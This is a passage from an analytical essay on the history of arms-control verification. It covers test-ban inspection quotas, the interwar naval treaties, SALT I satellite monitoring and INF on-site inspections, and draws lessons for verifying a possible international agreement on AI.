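These rules resemble managed access, but they left gaps. Khrushchev suggested confining inspections to earthquake zones. Kennedy objected that tremors in regions that don't normally have earthquakes would be the most suspicious. He conceded that one might occur beside a sensitive defence installation and called this a real problem, but said only that some arrangement could be found.

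Both sides also considered replacing people with instruments. In late 1962 Soviet officials favoured sealed automatic seismographs, known as "black boxes", because they assumed foreigners at a staffed station would spy. Khrushchev offered three and agreed that foreign personnel could help manage them. Kennedy replied that he would need more, in the regions with the most earthquakes. He said the boxes could reduce the number of suspicious events but could not replace visits.

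### From twenty inspections to seven

At first the Soviets wanted a veto over each inspection. In May 1959 Khrushchev suggested agreeing on a fixed number of inspections a year instead, so that nobody would need to vote on them, and added that "no large number would be necessary". American officials were then discussing a quota of 100 a year. John McCone, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, which built American nuclear weapons, doubted that even 100 would be enough.

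By 1960 the United States had settled on inspecting a fifth of the unidentified events above a certain size, or about 20 a year. The Soviets offered three. Dean later told Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, that the United States would accept 12 inspections if Soviet scientists were right that there were no more than 60 unidentified events a year. It would want one more for every five additional events, up to a maximum of 20 inspections.

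| Date | United States and Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | About 20 | 3 |
| 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3, then none from November |
| Late 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| Early 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | No number named | None |

The number of inspections the United States demanded fell partly because seismology improved. In 1962 Project Vela, a Pentagon research programme, found that the Soviet Union had fewer small earthquakes that could be mistaken for nuclear tests than American experts had believed. The Soviets took this as proof that inspections were unnecessary, but Kennedy's advisers thought some were still needed to deter cheating.

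A misunderstanding then made compromise harder. In December 1962 Khrushchev accepted two or three inspections, apparently believing that Dean had offered Kuznetsov two to four. Dean insisted he had never named a figure below eight. His aide supported him, but Soviet negotiators kept referring to the lower figure.

Dean also told Kuznetsov why he considered two or three inspections too few. The United States would never dare to use its last one, he said, and after the first there would be a great debate about whether to use the others. A quota of three might therefore mean a single visit in practice.

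The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported the American reduction to seven inspections in early 1963. Kennedy had privately authorised his disarmament chief, William Foster, to settle for five, but the Soviets would not discuss any number above three. The two sides still disagreed about how the inspections would work, so agreeing on a number might not have been enough.

### How much checking is enough?

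A rough calculation shows what these numbers were worth. Suppose that seismographs cannot identify $N$ events in a year, that five of them are secret tests, and that inspectors choose $n$ sites at random. The chance that they visit at least one of the tests is

$$1-\binom{N-5}{n}\Big/\binom{N}{n}$$

| Inspections a year | 60 unidentified events | 30 unidentified events |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 23% | 43% |
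| 7 | 47% | 76% |
| 12 | 69% | 94% |

Vela mattered so much because, with half as many unidentified events, three inspections would do almost as well as seven had before. Inspectors could have improved on these odds by using intelligence to choose their sites, but even an inspection at the right site might find nothing. Harold Brown, a scientific adviser to the American delegation, reported in 1959 that an inspection had only a "very small" chance of success.

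A government cannot tell from the arithmetic whether a 23% risk of a visit would deter cheating, or whether it could live with the tests that escaped inspection. In *The Politics of Verification*, the political scientist Nancy Gallagher follows this problem through test-ban negotiations from Eisenhower to Clinton. She finds that the dominant assumptions about verification in American policy shaped the domestic debate in ways that hindered stable agreements. Daley draws on this history in treating "adequate" verification as a political judgment.

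In the dispute over muffled explosions, for example, the physicist Edward Teller, a leading opponent of a ban, argued in 1958 that a country could weaken the seismic signal of an underground test. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation developed the idea that an explosion in a very large cavity would shake the surrounding rock much less. A government panel reported in 1959 that the theory had survived severe scrutiny, but that the excavation would be enormous and expensive.

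Officials drew different conclusions from the same theory. John McCloy, an adviser on disarmament, thought the difficulties of building such a cavity "almost insurmountable", whereas Brown came to think muffling was much easier than scientists had supposed. A country that cheated would also have had to hide the digging. Opponents of a ban argued that the possibility of evasion was enough to make it unworkable. Supporters replied that evasion would be very difficult and carry some risk of discovery.

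The argument was partly about the standard of proof. In March 1959 Christian Herter, the acting secretary of state, said that Washington would have to live with an "imperfect" system, and that Eisenhower wanted only a reasonable level of deterrence. McCone called this a "new concept", but other officials replied that nobody had ever expected perfection. Conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted an ironclad system.

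Technical objections were not always excuses. Muffling was physically sound, and Soviet scientists accepted American claims about it in private while denying them in public. But *The politics of verification* (1993), an article that shares its title with Gallagher's book, argues that in later talks opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainties in American monitoring and then treated them as a fatal flaw. In its account, the main obstacle was that several administrations were unwilling to face the question of whether they wanted to stop testing.

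How much verification officials demanded in the early 1960s also depended on which danger worried them most. Kennedy feared a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued that the United States ran a greater risk without a test ban than with one, even if inspections were imperfect. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, thought that only energetic testing could keep the country ahead, and saw the draft treaty as an invitation to cheat. Everyone in this debate treated nuclear weapons as a security matter, but those who feared their spread could accept looser verification than those who feared losing the lead.

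### Why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

In July 1963 Khrushchev said in East Berlin that the West was using inspection as a cover for intelligence work, and proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. He had rejected much the same offer from the United States and Britain the year before. Each side could monitor these environments from outside its rival's territory, so a treaty limited to them needed no inspectors.

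When the American envoy, Averell Harriman, and his British colleague, Lord Hailsham, reached Moscow two weeks later, they first raised a complete ban. Khrushchev withdrew his earlier offer of two or three inspections. When they promised safeguards against spying, he compared them to a cat that promises not to eat. The three governments agreed on a limited treaty within days and signed it on 5 August. ACDA's *Comprehensive Test Ban*, the US disarmament agency's own history, attributes the failure to reach a complete ban to disagreement over verifying underground tests.

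In Coe and Vaynman's terms this was a closed deal. The parties reached it by leaving out of the ban the tests they could not monitor from outside, which had military value. McNamara had pointed out in 1962 that a ban limited to the atmosphere would let the United States continue underground testing without worrying about Soviet cheating. In return for their support, the Joint Chiefs demanded an "aggressive" underground programme, well-funded laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests, and better monitoring of other countries. The Senate approved the treaty 80 to 19.

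Fallout from the superpowers' tests dropped sharply, a public health achievement, but underground testing became routine. The treaty is therefore limited evidence about replacing inspectors with outside monitoring. The governments banned tests that were easy to detect, which were also the tests many of their weapons designers could most easily give up.

### Espionage, or demands made to be refused?

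Soviet leaders had good reason to think that inspection would help American intelligence. Eisenhower and his advisers privately discussed the value of getting "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union. According to a secret American paper from 1963, which Coe and Vaynman cite, the main Soviet concern was that access to Soviet territory could help the United States choose targets for a strike on Soviet forces. A lesser concern was that inspectors would be an authority on Soviet soil that the leadership did not control.

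Khrushchev later gave a similar reason in his memoirs, writing that if Moscow had let inspectors in, "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." Protecting blueprints would not have helped, because he was trying to hide weakness rather than an advanced design. This may explain why American promises about routes and search areas did so little to reassure him. Soviet interest in black boxes fits this explanation, since a sealed seismograph could not observe the country as a travelling inspector could.

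But fear of spies does not explain the whole Soviet record. The Soviets offered three inspections in 1960, withdrew them in 1961, offered two or three in 1962, and withdrew them again in 1963. The danger from spies is unlikely to have risen and fallen this quickly, but Soviet interest in a complete ban may have. In November 1961 the Soviets had just finished a large series of tests, which their negotiator Semyon Tsarapkin justified by saying that the United States was ahead. By July 1963 they could have a treaty without inspectors.

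The 1962 offer also came weeks after the Cuban missile crisis had brought both countries close to nuclear war. Khrushchev wrote that the end of the crisis made it possible to settle the simpler question of testing. That danger may have made him more willing to admit inspectors, at least for a while. But he also believed he was accepting an American offer, so it is hard to say how much the crisis contributed.

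There is some evidence that Americans made demands expecting the Soviets to refuse. Coe and Vaynman report that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe for itself, confident that Soviet opposition would give it the moral high ground. In January 1959 Eisenhower agreed that if the talks had to break down, it should be over the control system. Later that month his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, said that public relations required the United States to keep pursuing a complete ban even if the chance of Soviet acceptance was one in a hundred.

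Kennedy made a similar calculation in 1962. He considered supporting a British plan because he was fairly sure that the Soviets would reject it and take the blame, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a guide to the official record. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study of US–Soviet and other dealings between rivals, lists competition for public opinion as one of the problems that hampered the talks, along with technical uncertainty and domestic pressure to resume testing.

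But a government that wanted only a refusal had little reason to keep reducing its demands. Kennedy cut the number of inspections he asked for from about 20 to seven in public and five in private, while his critics complained that he was already asking for too little. The numbers also had a technical basis, though it was partly mistaken. The charge of seeking a refusal fits some of the earlier proposals, and the officials who wanted to continue testing, much better than Kennedy's final offers.

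Neither explanation accounts very well for the gap between three and seven inspections. If any foreign inspector was a spy, three visits would already let spies in, though each further visit could reveal another part of the country. If Kennedy could accept five, American security did not require seven. The remaining problem was largely political. Kennedy would have had to defend a lower number before a sceptical Senate, and Khrushchev thought he had already accepted the American figure. In their letters that winter, Kennedy said he had hoped the Soviets would match his reduction, and Khrushchev replied that his two or three inspections were already a serious step towards the American side.

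## Limits checked without inspectors: warships in 1922 and strategic missiles in 1972

Like the 1963 test ban, the naval treaties signed at Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 did not provide for inspection. In them, the main naval powers limited the size, guns and total tonnage of their large warships. Even so, the two treaties together held back naval competition until the mid-1930s. The great powers also discussed limits on armies and air forces between the wars, but agreed on none.

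Governments considered all three services vital to their security, so security framing cannot explain why they limited only ships. Coe and Vaynman think they did so because ships were much easier to monitor from outside.

### Counting battleships

Battleships took years to build, usually in open yards, so spies and newspapers could follow the work. In 1921 the British Admiralty expected to learn fairly soon of any battleship or submarine under construction. France argued at the Washington conference that a country could hardly prepare its dockyards and lay a keel without the world knowing. American officials regarded large warships as "easy to count and difficult to hide".

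Slow construction gives observers many chances to detect a violation. Suppose, for illustration, that spies and journalists have a 10% chance each month of noticing a secret battleship that takes three years to build. The chance that it stays hidden until it is finished is $0.9^{36}$, or about 2%. There is an 85% chance that somebody notices it by the halfway point, which leaves at least 18 months to respond. If a factory could turn airliners into bombers in two months, the same observers would miss the conversion 81% of the time.

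Nobody could measure a ship precisely from outside, so a navy might have slightly exceeded its tonnage limit without being caught. The Admiralty accepted this in 1932 because a large excess would soon be discovered. This standard was close to the UNIDIR handbook's test of military significance.

Armies and air forces were harder to monitor. Conscription let a country expand its army quickly, and British officials noted that German staff officers could plan large formations as long as Germany had men of military age. Aircraft factories could switch from commercial to military production. American officials ruled out direct limits on military aircraft because nobody could verify which parts of the industry were civilian.

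Inspectors could have filled much of this gap. Under the Treaty of Versailles, the Allies had closely supervised German disarmament, including the distinction between civil and military aviation. Both Britain and France believed the system worked. France considered similar inspections necessary for any wider agreement on land or air forces, but Britain would not accept them.

### The bareness of the cupboard

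British cabinet papers record the reason. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and that Britain could tolerate this only as long as other countries did not know about it. The following year the First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister responsible for the navy, spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard".

Ministers worried most about what France would learn. Under the Locarno Treaty of 1925, Britain had guaranteed France against a German attack. If inspections revealed how small Britain's military stocks were, the French might conclude that the guarantee was worthless, and ministers feared that this would weaken the alliances that kept the peace. Britain was hiding its weakness from a country it had promised to defend, whereas the argument about AI is that a government will hide its strengths from a rival.

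American officials expected to lose more than they would gain from on-site inspections, and feared in particular that Japan would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines.

Internal papers like these are better evidence of governments' motives than speeches at a disarmament conference. They support the claim that governments keep inspectors out because they fear what inspectors might learn, but not the claim that security framing creates that fear.

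Coe and Vaynman found little support in the records for another possible explanation, that governments chose to limit warships because they wanted to restrict offensive weapons. Governments could not agree on which weapons were offensive, and each tended to describe the weapons it relied on as defensive.

Good monitoring could not keep the naval treaties in force once a major signatory no longer wanted them. Japan abandoned the limits in the 1930s after political changes at home.

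### The failed freeze of 1964

In January 1964 President Johnson proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union explore a verified freeze on the number and characteristics of their long-range nuclear missiles and bombers, and of the systems meant to shoot them down.

His own officials disagreed about how much inspection this would need. In its classified history of the Johnson years, ACDA called American intelligence in this field excellent, but it was more willing than the CIA or the Defense Department to rely on it. American negotiators never specified how many inspections they wanted, partly as a bargaining tactic and partly because of this disagreement.

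Some officials already thought that outside surveillance could replace some inspection. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, July 8*, the science adviser Jerome Wiesner suggested in 1963 that better intelligence might allow the United States to change its inspection terms. He added that a difference of 15% in the number of missiles no longer seemed very significant, which would mean that the United States didn't need to count every missile.

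President Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, went further in January 1964. In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs*, he wrote that "our own means of surveillance may be satisfactory" for cuts in strategic weapons and a ban on deploying missile defences. He did not say the same of a freeze on production, which could require inspectors in missile factories.

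That June the Committee of Principals, the senior officials who shaped American arms control policy, discussed how to verify the freeze. The State Department's *Summary of Actions* lists unresolved questions, including what controls to apply to launchers and whether spot inspections would need support from the air. The officials also discussed the risk of compromising intelligence sources. They decided not to control guidance systems or the re-entry vehicles that carry warheads back through the atmosphere.

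Other American papers from 1964 suggest that the government feared exposure. They contain warnings that inspecting re-entry vehicles might reveal secrets about American warheads. Officials also decided that inspecting the factories concerned would not be in the country's interest. One senior official later said that inspecting each other's inventories was no more acceptable to the Americans than to the Russians. The United States was therefore publicly asking for more access than it was comfortable granting.

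When the United States presented its terms in Geneva in August, it did not ask to verify existing stocks, but the Soviets still thought the plan involved too much inspection. Tsarapkin hinted in private that something might be possible if the Americans dropped their inspection demands, but he made no counterproposal. He may have had little to offer, because a freeze would have preserved American nuclear superiority, which the Soviet Union was unwilling to accept.

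The Soviet Union was willing to allow some inspection. In talks on general disarmament, it offered access to declared factories and, by 1964, to declared missiles at their launch sites. It refused to let inspectors search for undeclared factories and hidden weapons. The United States considered such searches essential, but they could lead inspectors almost anywhere.

After Khrushchev fell from power that October, ACDA drafted a simpler offer, a two-year halt to building new sites for land-based intercontinental missiles and missile defences. Each side would verify the halt by its own means. The draft excluded missiles at sea, partly because they were harder to verify. The Committee of Principals did not approve it. When ACDA proposed actual reductions in 1965, the CIA and the Joint Chiefs again objected to relying on American intelligence alone.

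They had some reason for caution. In April 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union had announced cuts in the production of nuclear material, with no inspections to check them, and American officials doubted whether the Soviet Union had stopped building two large reactors as it had promised.

### From missiles to launchers

The superpowers returned to the subject at a summit in 1967, and Johnson announced in July 1968 that they would begin talks. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August stopped the talks from starting, according to the University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control*. Later negotiations took two and a half years, and Nixon and Brezhnev signed the two SALT I agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Interim Agreement capped launchers for strategic missiles. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each side two missile-defence sites, with 100 interceptors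 at each.

| | Freeze proposal, 1964 | SALT I, 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| What it would limit | Missiles, bombers and missile defences, including their characteristics | Missile launchers and missile defences |
| How each side would check | Intelligence and on-site inspections | National technical means |
| Balance of forces | Clear American superiority | More Soviet launchers, more American warheads |
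| Outcome | No agreement | Agreement |

The Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, which reproduces a State Department account, mentions intensive research into ways of verifying an agreement without entering the other side's territory. Satellites were the most important of these. They could repeatedly photograph missile silos, which are large and fixed, and missile submarines were hard to hide during construction. But American satellites could not reliably count the missiles themselves, because a factory or storage depot might hold any number of spares, so negotiators limited silos and submarines instead.

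A photograph of a closed silo also cannot show how many warheads the missile inside carries. This was becoming a serious problem because MIRVs allow one missile to send several warheads to separate targets. The State Department's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting* shows that in 1969 American officials preparing for the talks still had to work out whether they could verify a MIRV ban.

SALT I limited neither warheads nor MIRVs. It left the Soviet Union with 1,618 land-based intercontinental missiles against 1,054 for the United States. According to a Defense Department history, the higher Soviet ceiling offset American advantages in warheads, MIRVs and accuracy. The United States therefore had a reason to leave warheads unrestricted even if it could have counted them.

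Between 1964 and 1972, American officials became willing to rely on spy satellites and chose limits that suited satellite monitoring. This explains the different outcomes in those two years more accurately than Coe and Vaynman's account, which attributes them to the arrival of the satellites in the years between. Khrushchev had remarked in 1963 that each side could already photograph the other by satellite, and ACDA's high opinion of American intelligence also predates the failure of the freeze.

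The balance of forces had also changed. By 1972 a cap on launchers no longer kept the Soviet Union behind the United States, as the 1964 freeze would have. Soviet leaders might therefore have rejected that freeze even if the Americans had asked for no inspections. The comparison supports the idea that outside monitoring helped, but can't show that it was decisive.

### A promise not to hide

A government could try to prevent satellite monitoring by blinding the satellites or building a roof over its silos. In the 1972 agreements, each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means of verification, such as satellites, and not to use deliberate concealment to impede them. Article XII of the ABM Treaty, which the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library reproduces, also required each side to use these means in keeping with generally recognised principles of international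 law.

The Soviet Union had rejected Open Skies as spying, but in 1972 it agreed not to obstruct American surveillance from space. Its own satellites received the same protection, and satellite surveillance brought no foreign officers into the country who could leave an agreed route or recruit agents.

SALT I was still a closed deal, but each side cooperated by promising to stay visible. In the bargaining model, these promises raised $\tau_c$, the chance of detection from outside. They probably added little exposure, because the satellites were already overhead.

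It is easier to see a silo from above than to tell what it is for. The Interim Agreement banned work on additional fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, a critical account from a conservative think tank, begins its list of alleged Soviet violations with new "special-purpose" silos, but these may have been launch control facilities. The two sides could discuss compliance and ambiguous situations in the Standing Consultative Commission, which the ABM Treaty created, according to NTI, a nuclear security organisation.

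### What a count of treaty clauses can show

Non-interference clauses may depend on a treaty having only two parties. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) analyses a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University that covers 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. All ten of the database's non-interference clauses and all seven of its bans on concealment come from bilateral treaties.

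In the dataset, bilateral treaties use the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time, while multilateral treaties use inspectors from an international institution 47% of the time. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that mutual inspection becomes too hard to coordinate when many states take part, and that findings from a neutral body are harder to dismiss as political.

The seventeen clauses on interference and concealment are a small sample, and they are probably not independent. The example treaties in the analysis (ABM, SALT I, INF and START) were all between Washington and Moscow, whose negotiators could reuse language from one treaty to the next. The pattern may therefore reflect one relationship between two countries with advanced satellites, rather than bilateral treaties in general. A larger group of states might still be able to make the same promise.

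The count also can't show whether these clauses make agreement more likely, because the dataset contains only treaties that states concluded. Testing that would require a comparison with failed negotiations, such as those over the 1964 freeze. The presence of a clause also doesn't show that the parties obeyed it. The analysis came out of a two-day research event and is best treated as a first look at the data.

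### What the limits left free

The naval treaties and SALT I count against the strongest version of the argument about AI. Governments regarded battleships and strategic missiles as vital to their survival but still agreed to limit them. They could get the assurance they wanted by observing from outside, so their reluctance to admit inspectors did not prevent a deal.

That reluctance influenced what they limited, and both agreements left room for competition to continue elsewhere. Britain and the United States would not open their forces to inspectors between the wars, which left ships as the best candidate for a treaty. The great powers spent less on large warships but went on arming in other ways. In 1972, SALT I capped the superpowers' silos and submarines but not their warheads, so each could put more warheads on the missiles it already had.

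In 1972 the United States accepted fewer launchers than the Soviet Union because it was ahead in things the agreement did not count. An AI agreement that relied on outside monitoring could have the same weakness if it capped large data centers but left developers free to get more out of each chip. The cap's value would depend on how far better methods could make up for less hardware.

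## The INF Treaty: how both superpowers came to accept inspectors, 1980–1987

SALT I depended on fixed silos, but the missiles that alarmed Europe in the late 1970s travelled on trucks. In 1977 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, which could carry three warheads about 5,000 kilometres. NATO decided in 1979 to seek talks on such missiles while preparing to station 572 American ones in Western Europe from late 1983. The American missiles were also mobile. According to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, they had ranges of 1,800 to 2,500 kilometres and could reach vital Soviet targets quickly.

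Both governments considered these weapons a matter of survival. The American Pershing II could threaten the leadership in Moscow with very little warning. Yet in December 1987 the two sides signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished the whole class of missiles and let officers from each side inspect the other's missile bases. Coe and Vaynman classify the treaty as an open deal and use it as their main test of when such deals are possible.

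### Why satellites were not enough

In a 1987 speech that Coe and Vaynman quote, ACDA director Kenneth Adelman said that mobile launchers can move often and at night and are far easier to conceal than silos. If a satellite photographs ten launchers at a base on Monday and ten in a forest on Thursday, nobody can tell from the pictures whether there are ten launchers or twenty. Satellites also could not count spares in storage, so verifying a ban on the missiles themselves required on-site inspection.

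The demand for inspectors therefore rose because the weapons had changed. Leaders on both sides had called nuclear missiles vital for decades, yet in 1972 they were still content to check them by satellite.

### The first round of talks, 1981–1983

The United States and the Soviet Union began preliminary talks in Geneva in late 1980. In November 1981 President Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its new missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its SS-20s and two older types of missile. The Soviets wanted a ceiling of 300 missiles and aircraft on each side, with British and French nuclear forces counting towards the Western total. They walked out of the talks on 23 November 1983, as the first American missiles were arriving in Europe.

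According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States asked in this round for "anytime, anywhere" inspections, with almost unlimited access to any site connected with missiles. The Soviets refused. In a later book on Soviet decision-making, Aleksandr Savelyev and Nikolay Detinov wrote that Moscow thought inspectors would look for the "strengths, weaknesses, and vital characteristics of Soviet weapons". Coe and Vaynman conclude that fear of exposure stalled the talks.

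This has less support in *Cleared Copy of "Overview of the INF Negotiations"* (1988), a history that the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) prepared for the Senate. In its account of these years, the two sides argued about numbers, aircraft and allied forces, and every Soviet proposal would have kept a large SS-20 force in Europe while allowing no new American missiles there. It mentions effective verification only as a general American requirement. ACDA dates the formal proposal to inspect suspect sites to March 1987, and the source that Coe and Vaynman cite for the earlier date is a newspaper article from that month.

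The Soviets may well have turned down earlier, less formal requests. But the first round would probably have failed even if neither side had feared the other's inspectors, because the Soviet Union would not yet accept equal limits.

### The Soviet leadership changes its mind

Talks resumed in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader. The decisive argument about inspection took place in Moscow the following year and concerned armies rather than missiles. Thirty-five states were negotiating in Stockholm over measures to make military exercises in Europe less alarming, and Western governments wanted the right to inspect those exercises.

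At a meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, in August 1986, the diplomat Oleg Grinevsky argued that inspections would benefit the Soviet Union because its officers would learn about American forces. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, objected that foreigners would discover how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe were and "see all that shame". The political members outvoted him, and he then went to discuss inspections with the Americans.

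The Stockholm Document followed in September. According to *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, Harahan's official American history of the inspections, states had to give 42 days' notice of any exercise involving more than 17,000 troops. Teams of four officers could inspect the exercise, and the host could not refuse. A state could make only one inspection a year in countries outside its own alliance, and just five took place in 1987, one of them American. The concession was small militarily, but the Soviet Union had now accepted inspections it could not veto, which it had resisted since the test-ban talks.

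Several accounts agree that the Soviet leadership gave way because it came to see inspection as less dangerous than it had feared. Savelyev and Detinov report that several Soviet agencies studied the question and decided that earlier fears had been exaggerated. The foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told military leaders that the American demands were "harmless enough". He wrote in his memoirs that Soviet opposition to inspection had been "basically an effort to hide our weaknesses and inadequacies". Coe and Vaynman take him to mean failings that would embarrass the generals, rather than ones an enemy could exploit in war. Inspections could even help Gorbachev, who wanted more control over the armed forces and the arms industry.

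This evidence should be read with care, because Shevardnadze was a reformer who had reason to portray his opponents as protecting their own incompetence. Akhromeyev also had a point, since NATO's planners would certainly have liked to know if Soviet divisions in Europe were disorganised. Khrushchev had refused inspectors partly to hide the same kind of weakness, as had British ministers in the 1930s. Gorbachev's government still had plenty to hide, but it had decided that hiding it would do more harm than good.

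Gorbachev met Reagan in Reykjavik, Iceland, that October. They agreed in principle to keep 100 warheads each on missiles of this class, with none in Europe. They also agreed to exchange data, to let observers watch missiles being destroyed, and to permit some inspection of those that remained. But two months later, Soviet negotiators were still reluctant to discuss the details, and Gorbachev had tied any INF agreement to limits on Reagan's missile-defence programme.

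### Asking for everything and being offered more

Gorbachev dropped that link on 28 February 1987, and the Americans presented a draft treaty within days. Their verification proposals followed on 12 March. According to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. seeks on-site policing of N-missiles pact*, a State Department spokesman said they included "inspection and a permanent presence" at key installations. The most far-reaching proposal would have let inspectors visit suspect sites at short notice, even if the host had never declared them.

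A month later Gorbachev told George Shultz, the US secretary of state, that he would accept more intrusive inspection than the Americans were prepared for. The chief Soviet negotiator, Yuli Vorontsov, pointed out that the United States would send inspectors only to the gates of missile factories, whereas his government would let them inside.

The National Security Archive (2019), a research institute that published declassified papers from both governments, says the Soviets surprised the Americans by accepting their "any time and place" proposal. But the draft treaty Soviet negotiators presented on 27 April was less generous than Gorbachev's offer, as the table shows.

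| | American proposal, March 1987 | Soviet draft, April 1987 | Treaty, December 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections to check the first exchange of data | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inspections of missile destruction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Missile factories | Permanent monitoring of declared sites | Inspection of state and private plants | A permanent post outside one plant in each country |
| Undeclared suspect sites | Yes, at short notice | No | No |

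By June the Soviets were also demanding access to American military bases in third countries around the world and to any site in the areas of Western Europe where the United States deployed its missiles. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, Soviet negotiators could not explain key parts of their own position, while their government boasted publicly that it wanted stricter inspection than the Americans did. This is an American account of Soviet behavior, but Coe and Vaynman also think some of the Soviet offers were bluffs.

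Soviet officials were genuinely interested in inspection, though. The papers of Vitaly Kataev, who advised Gorbachev and helped organise Soviet arms control policy, show that officials were considering inspections of missile factories before the Reykjavik summit.

### The American retreat

American negotiators now had to consider what the Soviets would see in the United States. An inspector with the right to go anywhere might learn about stealth aircraft, advanced radar or American arms makers' industrial processes. The CIA reportedly recommended against any on-site inspections. Officials joked about the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because the Soviets could have inspected the factory that made the cereal.

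Maynard Glitman, the chief American negotiator on these missiles, wrote in his memoirs that accepting the same monitoring at home began to look like "a very expensive trade off". He feared the negotiations might fail because any system that came close to certain detection would show Soviet inspectors critical information about American defences. William Burns, who succeeded Adelman at ACDA, told Congress in 1988 that inspection anywhere at any time "unnecessarily places at risk U.S. national security interests".

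The United States therefore dropped its demand to inspect suspect sites. In its history for the Senate, ACDA explained that officials had weighed the benefits for verification against Soviet access to sensitive facilities and private property, and had settled on inspections short of "anywhere, anytime". Some Americans wanted stricter verification. For example, in *The Verification Issue*, a Heritage Foundation report from August 1987, Dewey (1987) called for very strict provisions because of past Soviet violations.

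ACDA also gave a technical reason. The United States had proposed suspect-site inspections when the plan was for each side to keep 100 warheads. On 22 July 1987 Gorbachev agreed to give up these missiles everywhere, along with a class of shorter-range ones. American officials had been saying for months that a complete ban would be simpler to verify.

A ban was easier to verify than a limit. If each side had kept 100 warheads, which for the Soviets meant 33 SS-20s, it would also have kept bases, crews and test flights. An SS-20 seen on a country road might then have been legal, and the Americans would have had to work out how many others there were. Under a ban, a single SS-20 seen after the deadline would have proved a violation, and the Soviets could not have hidden secret missiles among legal ones.

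As Coe and Vaynman argue, a ban also makes each hidden weapon matter more. This was less of a concern under the INF Treaty because both superpowers still had thousands of other nuclear warheads. A ban on an AI activity might be easier to check than a cap if no permitted activity resembled the banned one, but a single secret violation could matter far more than a few extra missiles would have in 1987.

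The ban does not fully explain the retreat. Verification was still delaying the treaty in November 1987, less than a month before the signing, and participants recalled that one of the hardest disputes was over American sites that the United States wanted to exclude. ACDA also had a reason to present the retreat as a sensible response to the ban, because it wrote its history while the Senate was considering the treaty.

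### The system they agreed on

The treaty text, reproduced in the U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987), starts from a detailed exchange of data. Each side declared the number, location and technical characteristics of its missiles and launchers, and had to update the figures every six months. The Soviets handed over their data in four instalments, the last of them six days before the signing. Inspectors then checked the declarations in several ways:

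| Type of inspection | Timing | What inspectors checked |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 30 to 90 days after the treaty took effect | The declared numbers |
| Elimination | When a side destroyed its missiles | That the missiles could not be used again |
| Close-out | Within 60 days of the scheduled closing of a site | That missile activity there had ended |
| Short-notice | 20 a year for three years, then 15 a year for five and 10 a year for five | Declared and former sites |
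| Portal monitoring | Continuously, for up to 13 years | Large items leaving one plant in each country |

The short-notice quotas allowed each side a total of 185 inspections. In 1963 Kennedy and Khrushchev had failed to agree on whether to allow three a year or seven. In the first two months of inspections, according to Harahan, American teams of ten could visit 130 sites in the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and East Germany. Soviet teams could visit 31 in the United States and five allied countries in Western Europe, each of which had to consent.

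The two sides also disagreed about what inspectors should do when they arrived. The Soviets first assumed that inspectors would count whatever missiles the host showed them, and wanted enough notice to prepare each site. The Americans insisted on surprise inspections and the right to search. In the end, inspectors could look inside any structure or object at the site big enough to hold a banned missile, missile stage or launcher.

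This rule protected secrets by letting anything too small to hold a missile part stay closed. A similar rule would be hard to use for AI, because a storage drive containing a model's weights can fit in a pocket.

The treaty still relied on satellites too. Up to six times a year, the United States could ask to view by satellite a base for the SS-25, a larger mobile missile that the treaty allowed. The Soviets then had six hours to open the garage roofs and move the missiles into the open. As in SALT I, each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide banned weapons from them.

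Reagan liked to quote the Russian proverb "trust, but verify", and the On-Site Inspection Agency, which the Pentagon created to carry out the American inspections, described the treaty as based on this idea. But inspectors had no right to visit an undeclared warehouse, and American officials understood that the Soviets could hide some violations. The aims the White House listed in a briefing (Reagan Library, 1988) did not require certainty. They were to build confidence in the agreement, deter cheating, and detect violations early enough to respond.

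If the Americans used their quota to inspect 20 of 130 sites at random each year, any given site would have about a 15% chance of a visit in one year and about a 39% chance over three years. This made it risky to keep banned missiles at a declared base. To find missiles hidden anywhere else, the United States had to rely on its own intelligence.

By the middle of 1991 the two countries had destroyed all their declared missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American, with inspectors watching. The On-Site Inspection Agency later counted almost 500 American inspections in the former Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and nearly 300 visits by Soviet and then Russian teams.

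### Looking at a missile without learning its design

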